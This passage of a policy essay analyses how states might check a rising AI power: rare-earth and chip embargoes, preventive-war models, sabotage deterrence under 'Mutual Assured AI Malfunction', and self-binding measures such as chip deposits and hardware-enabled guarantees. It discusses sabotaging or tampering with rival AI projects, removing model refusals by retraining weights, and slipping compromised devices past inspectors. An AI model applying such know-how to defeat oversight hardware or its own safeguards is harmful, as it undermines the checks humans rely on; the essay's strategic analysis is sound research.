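| April 2025 | Required licenses for seven rare earths | Raised tariffs on China above 100 percent; stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China |
| May to July 2025 | Cut its own tariffs and promised faster licenses | Cut tariffs; lifted new limits on chip-design software and aircraft parts; let H20 sales resume |
| October and November 2025 | Announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year | Cut one 20 percent tariff to 10 percent; suspended port fees on Chinese ships and a rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries |
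| November 2026 | Extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 | Extended its side of the truce; restricted remote access to AI chips |

The wider controls of October 2025 would have covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, just as American rules cover foreign products made with American chip technology. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that Beijing paused the Chinese controls after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The licenses for the first seven elements stayed in force. Both governments formalized the latest extension of the truce on November 9, 2026 (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026).

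China's controls on magnet exports are the clearest recent case of a supply control restraining the United States. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said publicly that allowing H20 chip sales was part of the agreement on magnets, so China used its control over magnets to loosen US controls on chips. The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales may be another case, since it came soon after the US-China summit. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for such sales, so it is difficult to say how much China's pressure contributed.

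The concessions had limits. The United States kept its ban on Nvidia's best chips, and it announced the remote-access rule four days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Beijing did not immediately retaliate by restricting minerals. On November 24 it extended a separate pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though it still forbids sales to the American military (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). China has shown that it can make Washington trade away particular restrictions, but not that it can make Washington slow the American AI program, which as far as anyone knows it has not tried to do.

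The rare-earth chokepoint will also weaken with use. After China held back shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mining company and found ways to use less rare-earth material. Japan reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but this took roughly a decade.

### What an embargo leaves running

Cutting off a country's supply of new chips takes longer to hurt it than cutting off its gas, which leaves people cold within a week, because the country still has its old chips. If it retires a fraction r of its computing capacity each year and adds nothing, it has (1 − r)^t of the original capacity after t years.

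| Retired each year | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 72% | 61% | 52% |
| 25% | 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% |
| 35% | 65% | 42% | 27% | 18% |

If owners retire 25 percent of their remaining chips each year, 56 percent are still running after two years. The true rate would probably be lower under an embargo. Companies usually replace chips when better ones come out rather than when the old ones fail, so owners who couldn't get replacements would keep using the chips they had.

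Better methods could more than make up for the lost chips. Suppose researchers halve the number of chips needed for a given task every year. A state that retires a quarter of its remaining chips each year could then do 1.5 times as much work after one year and 2.25 times as much after two, without buying any new chips.

An embargo could still shrink the state's lead, since others would keep buying. Suppose the leading state has 75% of the world's computing power, about the American share in May 2025. If it retires a quarter of its capacity a year and the rest of the world's capacity grows by half each year, the others catch up in about 19 months. If their capacity doesn't grow, it takes almost four years. A state close to a decisive advantage might need much less time, so an embargo imposed once the danger was obvious would probably come too late.

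Some cutoffs work faster. A cloud company can close an account in minutes. Lithography machines need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so a chip factory could start losing output within months if these stopped. But a state that sees an embargo coming can prepare for it. Chinese chipmakers bought so many machines before tighter controls took effect that China made up nearly half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024.

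### Would AI help the target find substitutes?

A leading state under embargo would use the world's best AI to look for ways around it. AI can already help design chips and rewrite software for unfamiliar hardware, and it might find magnets that need less dysprosium. The easiest substitute may be a training method that needs fewer chips, because it can be tested without building a new factory.

Physical substitutes would take longer to build. ASML needed about two decades and many specialized suppliers to develop an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine reliable enough for factories. A rival would have to polish mirrors, run thousands of test wafers and find out why they failed. If a substitute normally takes ten years to build, seven of them for construction and testing, then doing the other three years of work ten times faster cuts the total to 7.3 years. AI might also shorten the testing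 by choosing better experiments or spotting defects sooner, and a state with capable robots could work around the clock.

Huawei's roadmap is some evidence that money and skill don't remove such delays quickly, although Huawei has not had AI much better than everyone else's. No state is known to have used greatly superior AI to escape an embargo. I suspect AI would help a lot with software, moderately with materials, and least with lithography, so an embargo there would last longest.

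### Could America's allies use their chokepoints?

Allies have used chokepoints on each other before. In July 2019, during a dispute over forced labor in the Second World War, Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals that South Korea bought mostly from Japanese companies. Japan gained very little, even though its chokepoint was nearly ideal. Korean factories kept running, Samsung and others found new suppliers, and some Japanese companies lost sales they never fully recovered. Japan ended the restrictions in 2023.

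Acting against the United States would be riskier. ASML's best machines use a light source made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against a Dutch embargo by halting production of the machines altogether. South Korea and Japan host American troops and rely on American nuclear weapons, and their chipmakers use American design software. Taiwan could do the most immediate damage by withholding new chips, but it is the ally least able to risk losing American arms and support against China. TSMC's factories in Arizona will gradually reduce the damage Taiwan could do.

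The Netherlands probably has the most freedom because it belongs to the European Union, which could retaliate with its own tariffs. A joint threat by all four would be harder to punish and would leave the United States with no quick alternative. In the simple test, C would be very large, but q is the difficulty because Washington could offer any of them a private deal.

These countries are more likely to use their position to protect their own access to American AI. They could, for example, make deliveries of memory or machines conditional on guaranteed use of the best models, though none is known to have tried this during the June 2026 suspension. A country without such a position can't acquire one quickly. Winter-Levy and his colleagues at Carnegie point out that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

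The United States' allies might become more willing to act if they came to believe that it would soon be able to dictate to them, because they would then have less to lose. By then, though, American data centers would already be full of the chips they had supplied.

### Would the same tools work on a leading China?

The holders of most chokepoints would be more willing to act against China, and several already do. How well the tools worked would depend on how China had taken the lead. If it had used rented and smuggled chips, other countries could cut off the rentals quickly and the supply of new chips more slowly. If it had used better training methods on modest hardware, limiting its chips would still restrict how many copies of its models it could run. If it led because it made enough good chips at home, it would already have escaped the main embargo, although its factories might still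 need foreign parts.

China would also retaliate, as it did against the Netherlands in 2025. That September, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, which packages most of its products. Although the chips cost only a few cents each, carmakers soon warned of shortages, Honda cut production, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

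## Could rivals stop the advantage before it becomes decisive?

Sanctions and export controls can take years to slow an AI program. A rival that thought it had only months could instead hack, sabotage or bomb the program's data centers. This would be a preventive attack, made to stop another state from becoming stronger later. The rival would have to act while the leading state was still vulnerable, when nobody could be sure that the leader's advantage would become decisive.

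### Why states may fight even when both know the facts

A preventive war can start without the misjudgments that cause many wars, as the political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep its word. It therefore cannot make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because the state making it will either benefit from keeping it or be unable to break it.

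In the simplest version of the model, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Either can go to war instead, and the winner takes whatever the war leaves of the prize from then on. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- p₁ is the declining state's chance of winning a war in the first period.
- p₂ is its chance in the second period, after the rising state has grown.
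- d is the share of the prize that a war destroys.
- n is how much the second period matters compared with the first. It is large if the second period stands for a long future.

A declining state that fights immediately can expect p₁(1 − d)(1 + n). If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize in the first period. In the second period, the rising state has to offer only what the declining state could then expect from a war, p₂(1 − d). Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + n × p₂(1 − d), and the declining state attacks if fighting immediately is worth more than that.

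Suppose p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.1, d is 0.2 and n is 1. Fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to the declining state, and waiting is worth at most 1.08, so it attacks. Both states would do better under a deal that gave the declining state all of the first prize and half of the second. The declining state would get 1.5 instead of 1.28, and the rising state would get 0.5 instead of the 0.32 it can expect from war. The deal fails because the declining state knows that the rising state would offer only 0.08 when the second period came.

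| Illustrative case | p₁ | p₂ | d | n | Fighting | Waiting, at most | The declining state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 | attacks |
| A smaller shift in power | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | waits |
| Even odds today | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.08 | waits |
| Even odds and a long future | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 4.40 | 1.80 | attacks |
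| The same, but war destroys nearly everything | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.28 | 1.05 | waits |

A decisive advantage would be permanent or nearly permanent, so n would be large. The fourth row shows that even a state with no better than even odds might then fight. The last row shows how nuclear weapons would discourage fighting. Sabotage is tempting because it might keep p₂ from falling without a war.

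In this version, the declining state knows exactly what will happen. Patell and Guest work out what a rival would do if it were unsure whether the leading state would turn aggressive after gaining its advantage. If the rival would lose 20 in a preventive conflict and 100 if subjugated, it attacks when it thinks the chance of aggression is above 20 percent (20/100). This assumes the attack is sure to work. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 40 percent.

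### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a national strategy on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage it. Rivals would have reason to fear the project because a state with a superintelligence could dominate them if it kept control, or endanger everybody if it lost control.

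"Superintelligence Strategy" describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. It argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. The responses it describes escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers.

Much of their advice is about keeping a crisis on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. They say governments should make sure each side understands the ladder, develop cyberattacks so that they don't have to start with missiles, and build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. Governments should also help one another distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services, through inspections if necessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that countries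 could limit their own AI infrastructure, so that a secret dash for superintelligence would take longer and rivals would have more time to notice it.

This strategy requires the leading state to leave its most valuable industry open to attack. The United States accepted a similar bargain in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but withdrew once it decided it wanted missile defenses.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

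| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes, since raising each estimate by ten points gives 39 percent and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because Russia can't compete in AI any other way.

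### Could a rival see it coming?

The first step depends on what China can find out. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, because American AI companies' security is probably too weak to keep it out. Even a rapid takeoff might last months or years, long enough for China to notice. American companies also publish a great deal, and a forecasting group with no access to secrets has estimated how much AI is speeding up research at one of them.

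Working out what a development means is harder than learning about it. Delaney points out that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, so they could have accurate reports from inside an American laboratory and still not be alarmed. Rivals could also be alarmed without good reason, since outsiders can't easily tell what the chips in a data center are computing.

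MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as an extreme danger, argues in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines in MAIM are unclear and that states could not monitor them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI program grows through a series of new buildings and slightly larger training runs, none of which seems worth a war on its own.

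Delaney, drawing on the published replies to the critics, answers that a vague line can still deter. No NATO country has said exactly what would make it shoot down a Russian drone, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever fire. A rival could also show where its line was by starting with small cyberattacks and leaving time for talks.

This is a good answer about deterrence, but it doesn't help the rival decide when to act. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that the leader is making a real bid for dominance. The rival's spies would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of years without a bid. An alarm would then have only a 32 percent chance of being real (0.045/0.14). If a successful bid would certainly mean subjugation, a rival with a 20 percent threshold for attacking would attack, and about two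 times in three it would be responding to a false alarm.

### Could it do enough damage?

The most detailed case against MAIM comes from RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who published a critique in 2025. Mazarr restates and extends it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is concentrated in relatively few places for now, and that even a state able to harden or spread out its data centers would lose time and money doing so.

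How much a rival would have to destroy depends on who leads. By May 2025 figures, China would have to destroy four-fifths of American computing power to reduce it to China's level. If China led, the United States might have fewer large sites to attack on Chinese territory, but Chinese companies rent much of their computing power abroad. Bombing those sites would mean attacking uninvolved countries, although Washington could try to get the leases canceled instead.

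Rivals could slow a program by tampering with its models as well as by destroying its buildings. A developer that suspected tampering might not dare to use a model for military purposes, even if no tampering had happened. Physical destruction would cause a longer delay, since replacing specialized chips and electrical transformers takes time. But copies of the trained models could survive elsewhere, along with the researchers and their knowledge.

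A state that sabotaged its rival would also have to hold back its own program. If it sped up instead, it would look like it was seeking dominance itself. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to slow down, which would make it easier for the United States to accept a joint pause.

Better defenses could make the situation more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Mazarr adds that a state might reach superintelligence before anyone attacked it and use its new capabilities to block any attack. If both sides believed this, the leader would want to hurry and its rival would want to strike early.

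### The record against nuclear programs

States have sabotaged or bombed several nuclear programs, which gives some evidence of how long the damage lasts and how the victims respond.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981, before it had started running. France had built the reactor and inspectors were watching it, so Iraq would have had difficulty using it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt it, but Saddam Hussein then set up a secret program to enrich uranium, and the staff grew from several hundred to several thousand. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the attack turned a drifting effort into a determined one. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later, and the war and the inspections afterward ended the program. Defenders of the raid can fairly say that nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working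 reactor.

The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the control room saw normal readings. The United States and Israel reportedly developed it, though neither has officially admitted it. The worm probably wrecked about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to about two years. Iran replaced the machines, and within three years it had about twice as many as before the attack. It also invested in hacking, and American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks.

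In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed some of the country's nuclear scientists. On June 22 the United States joined in and dropped its largest conventional bombs on the underground plant at Fordow. President Trump said the sites were "obliterated." An early American intelligence assessment was that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

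The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, in a much larger campaign, partly because of its nuclear program. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that May, Iran still rejected a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb.

| Attack | Delay | Effect on the target's resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Ended one possible route to a bomb; the effect on the date is disputed | Much stronger, and secret |
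| Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 | Months to about two years | Undiminished; Iran expanded enrichment |
| Iran, June 2025 | Official estimates from months to two years | No sign of surrender; less access for inspectors |

The clearest success came in September 2007, when Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria. Syria did not rebuild it. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, and Assad denied that the building had been a reactor, so he could avoid retaliating without admitting weakness. But Syria had depended on North Korean help, and its civil war began less than four years later.

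Agreements have sometimes gained more time than attacks have. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened the time Iran would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, and inspectors could check that Iran was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018.

Sabotage could be more effective against AI than these cases suggest, because a six-month delay meant little in a nuclear program that took decades but would cancel most of a seven-month lead in AI. But the saboteur would have to attack again whenever the leader recovered, and the leader would be expecting it after the first attack. The Iraqi and Iranian cases also suggest that the leader would make its program more secret, so the next attack would be harder to aim.

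### Would anyone attack a nuclear power?

Iraq, Iran and Syria had no nuclear weapons at the time of these attacks. Two states far stronger than China considered attacking its nuclear program in the 1960s. The United States considered it in 1963 and 1964, before China's first test, and decided against it. In 1969, when China had only a few bombs, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react if they struck Chinese nuclear sites, but they did not go ahead.

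An attack on American or Chinese data centers would carry a much greater risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that either country is unlikely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence are also likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The paper argues that such a gamble is most likely if a rival's AI is visibly improving itself rapidly. A crisis over Taiwan could also lead to an attack on data centers, because the two countries might already be fighting.

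In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain why a government might decide to attack a rival's AI project. It would believe it was certain to lose its independence if the rival succeeded. A limited attack using hackers or conventional missiles might provoke only a limited response, because the victim would also want to avoid nuclear war. They argue that a race would avoid this danger only if rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win. For now, China seems to think it can at least keep up. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official views describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If Chinese laboratories fell years behind, that confidence might disappear.

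Covert attacks are easier to imagine. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, divides the ways to prevent an attack on an AI project into three kinds: making the attack likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering the rival something better than attacking. Threatening retaliation works poorly if the victim can't prove who was responsible. States already hack one another constantly without going to war, so cyberattacks meant to slow a rival's AI wouldn't break a settled norm. But their effects are also the most likely to be brief.

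Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They consider it more likely that a state would attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In Powell's terms, the likelihood of preventive war depends on the size of the coming shift in power, the present odds of victory and the destructiveness of war. A state that already had AGI would have better present odds than a state without it, and would know from experience how valuable the technology was, while the other state would have to guess. The American nuclear monopoly is evidence against this view, since the United States chose not to fight to preserve it. But the Soviet army made that war unattractive, and a monopoly on AGI might reduce the expected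 losses from a war more than the nuclear monopoly did.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any state that bid for dominance. In practice, the state with the best AI would probably also have the best hackers, so the weaker rival might become the target. If the leader feared that the follower was about to catch up, it could sabotage the follower's data centers and justify the attack as prevention.

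RAND has been rehearsing AI crises with people who might have to manage real ones. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, reported in October 2025 that RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions over the previous year, using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders took part for more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players per session. In the format described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players face an acute crisis for American security or the American economy, and someone playing the national security adviser leads them in working out what it means and how to respond.

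The exercise is meant to find gaps in plans and powers before a crisis exposes them. A session on an American emergency is weak evidence of whether Beijing would order an attack. Players also don't face the fear or bureaucratic resistance of a real crisis, and they don't have to live with their choices after the two-hour session ends.

### Threats or resilience?

Mazarr's strongest criticism is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay ready to strike first on uncertain evidence. He and his colleagues predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in their 2025 critique. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They think a race for superintelligence could produce confrontations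 more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue, in reply to critics, that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival. They see MAIM as a way to make such threats safer by agreeing on signals and limits in advance. If they are right about how states would behave, refusing to plan for it would be a mistake, but planning could also make sabotage more likely. A government that had prepared options for disabling a rival's data centers, and told its officials when to use them, would be readier to act on a false alarm.

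Mazarr recommends that the United States and China improve their intelligence gathering, stay close to each other in AI, and promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Above all, he wants them to make their societies and AI industries harder to hurt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that there is no single moment when one side could seize control. Even if he is wrong, his plan has some value, because a country that can survive an AI-enabled attack has less reason to panic.

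Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a similar case for riding out the transition. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, and draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

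The two camps would design data centers in opposite ways. Delaney notes that people who favor MAIM might choose a remote site and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor the site and, if necessary, interfere without using missiles. People who want to ride out the transition would disperse the chips, conceal them and defend them as well as possible. Stronger protection is more likely, because companies have commercial reasons to protect their models and governments don't want spies to steal them.

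Resilience makes a preventive war less likely, but its effect on a leading state's power depends on what becomes resilient. A follower has less to fear from the leader if it protects its own power grid, military networks and command posts, but it loses a way to stop the leader if the leader protects its data centers. If the United States, which is already ahead, followed Frelinger and Mueller's advice, China would find it harder to interrupt an American bid for dominance. The United States would have the same difficulty if China took the lead and hid its chips in the mountains.

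## Can the leading state bind itself?

Rivals that can't safely interrupt a leading state's AI program have to judge whether that state will leave them alone once it has a decisive advantage. Its promises are hard to trust because a state that has grown much stronger may have no reason to keep them, the same problem that can lead to preventive war. To be believed, the leader has to give something up while it still has a reason to.

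### The American bargain after 1945

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry thinks the United States did something like this after the Second World War. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that the winner of a major war can dominate the other states, withdraw, or build an order that they accept. In 1945 weaker states feared that the United States would either dominate or abandon them. Institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and NATO gave them a say and made American conduct easier to predict. In return they accepted American leadership, so the United States needed less force to get its way, and the rules might outlast its lead. Ikenberry thinks democracies can strike such bargains more easily, because foreigners can follow their debates, lobby their officials and see policy changes coming.

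Randall Schweller, another political scientist, objected that these institutions did little to restrain the United States when it mattered. Plenty of evidence supports him. The United States has a veto in the Security Council and enough votes to block major decisions at the IMF. The NATO treaty lets each member decide what help to send. When Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, Washington stopped taking part in the case and withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

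The institutions worked better when other members could retaliate. In 2003 President George W. Bush lifted his tariffs on steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them and the European Union prepared tariffs of its own. Ikenberry's bargain also depends on a leader that needs cooperation and expects its lead to shrink. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would neither need cooperation nor expect its lead to shrink, so it would have to accept limits before it gained that advantage, while it was still unsure how far ahead it would get.

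### Four ways to make a promise costly

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They call this policy "restraint" and argue that it serves American interests, since a reassured rival is less likely to start a preventive war. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* recommends a different kind of restraint, with fewer military commitments abroad and more investment at home. That might calm some rivals, but a country that withdraws its troops could still build the means to disarm every other state.

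Any promise of restraint faces the power shift problem, which is that today's penalties may seem trivial to a much stronger state. It also faces what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A different government may have to keep the promise, and the government that made it may change its aims as domination becomes possible. Suppose each presidential term has a 10 percent chance of turning a restrained government into an aggressive one. The chance that this has happened is 19 percent after two terms and 27 percent after three. A rival that would attack once the risk reached 20 percent could therefore attack because of the three-term risk, even if it trusted the current president completely.

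States make promises believable by attaching costs to them. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
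| Reducible cost | Up front, but it recovers the money if it behaves | A deposit |

A state can use sunk and installment costs to show that it is willing to fight, but not to show restraint. Suppose the leader would lose 20 in a preventive war, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 120, because it would avoid the war and dominate its rivals later. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive leader from signaling restraint would therefore deter the restrained one too.

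Deposits and tying hands are more promising because they make breaking the promise less profitable. But both kinds of leader would usually still make the promise, so the rival wouldn't learn which kind it faced. The rival would be reassured only if the penalty was large enough to deter an aggressive leader from breaking the promise. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive leader fears being overtaken so much that it would rather go to war immediately than leave its advantage unused. A heavy enough penalty could then make it refuse to promise, which would reveal that it was aggressive.

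### How large would a deposit have to be?

In the model, a deposit works only if it is worth at least as much as the leader would gain by breaking the promise. If the leader might get the deposit back by force, it has to be larger, at least the gain divided by the chance of losing the deposit. This is the simple test again, with the deposit as C and the chance of losing it as q.

| Gain from domination | Chance of losing the deposit | Smallest deposit that deters |
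|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 100% | $10 trillion |
| $10 trillion | 50% | $20 trillion |
| $40 trillion | 50% | $80 trillion |

The amount in the first row is about a third of annual US output. In the last row, AI has made the economy and the prize four times as large, so a $20 trillion deposit that was adequate when the state paid it would now be a quarter of the amount needed.

A large enough deposit would also solve most of the type shift problem, because it would deter an aggressive successor too, unless the successor valued domination more than the deposit. But no legislature is likely to approve a deposit that large, and the leading state could behave until it got the money back.

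Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the leader could keep using. The United States would put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and run them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Rivals could send people to count them, which is far easier than inspecting a secret laboratory. Replacing the chips would cost much less than $20 trillion, but losing them could hurt the leader far more than losing the same amount of money, because the chips would be part of its advantage.

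The deposit would shrink as the chips aged. If 25 percent were retired each year, chips worth twice the gain from an attack would be worth less than that gain after about two and a half years, so the leader would have to keep adding more. The host would also have to act before the leader's hackers or soldiers reached the site. The leader would have to hit its victim and the deposit at the same time, which is harder than hitting the victim alone, though perhaps not much harder for a state that could disarm a nuclear power.

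### Removing the option

The leader could instead try to make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees.

The simplest way for the leading state to bind itself would be through a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. It could require American models to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help plan attacks on them. Rivals could read the document but would have trouble checking that military models followed it. They would have to know that every model they had heard of complied and that no others existed. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its refusals with a little extra training. And a model that refused to design a weapon might still do the physics that made the weapon possible.

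The refusals would also have to carry over to each new generation of models that AI helps build. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because developers may need to change a model's goals if they discover a mistake. For now, a clause about sovereignty would only state an intention, and a later government might remove it with little embarrassment.

Hardware could enforce some of the leading state's commitments. *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. In the strictest version, it would accept new rules only if all or most member states had signed them cryptographically. To leave such an agreement, the leader would have to make new chips without the device, which would give other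 states time to respond.

Rivals would need to trust the device, so they would have to help make it. Each side could design one of two guard processors, and the machine would lock if their outputs differed. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Inspectors could watch the factories and take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. With 100, the chance would be about 10 percent, and one compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model. Developing the technology could take several years, and inspectors would still have to track older chips that lacked it.

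States would also disagree about what the hardware should guarantee. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a sovereignty guarantee, under which the leader may get as far ahead as it likes but may not threaten others, from a balance-of-power guarantee, which keeps it from getting too far ahead. The second could cap training runs, require the leader to share its best models, or let each bloc switch off much of the other's computing power. Leaders would much prefer the first, but followers have good reason to insist on the second while they still have leverage. Under a sovereignty guarantee, they might be too weak to object by the time someone invented a new weapon that the agreement did not cover.

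The leading state could also build limits into its weapons. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", defensive systems that could not be used to attack. For example, a missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. American nuclear weapons already have coded locks that keep an unauthorized crew from using them, but the locks do not stop the president. Active shields would reassure rivals only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal and rivals were sure the leader was not secretly building ordinary weapons. A shield that fired only after an enemy attack would also have to recognize an attack, and its owner might fake one to unlock it.

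A rival could more easily check a promise to share a defense, since it could test its own copy. In 1986 President Reagan offered to share American missile defenses with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share milking machines.

### Why modest reassurance could still help

These measures look hopeless partly because they are meant for the worst case, in which a rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Real governments would be much less sure. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use the advantage to destroy other states' independence.

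Suppose the rival puts the chance of each at 60 percent, given the ones before it. The chance of all three is then 22 percent, just above the 20 percent at which it would attack. If American diplomacy and a few new laws lowered the third probability to 50 percent, the combined chance would fall to 18 percent and the rival would wait. A rival that was certain of the first two would wait only if the third probability fell from 60 percent to 20.

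A rival that expects to catch up also needs reassurance only until it does. If AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, the leader will have repeated chances to show how it behaves with each new capability. It could use a new cyberweapon sparingly, or cooperate against terrorists who wanted to make pathogens. But an aggressive leader could do the same for a few years. Modest reassurance is therefore much better at preventing a panicked attack on the leader than at restraining a leader that is waiting for its chance.

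### Congress and the first strike

One advantage of laws over model specifications is that rivals can read the laws and watch whether the government obeys them. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who starts fighting without Congress's approval must report it within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days.

Presidents have found ways around legal limits on their use of force. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities," and in 2018 government lawyers said that strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. An AI-enabled attack might fit these exceptions better. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. As Patell and Guest point out,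 an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A president can also limit advance notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders, or give none and explain later.

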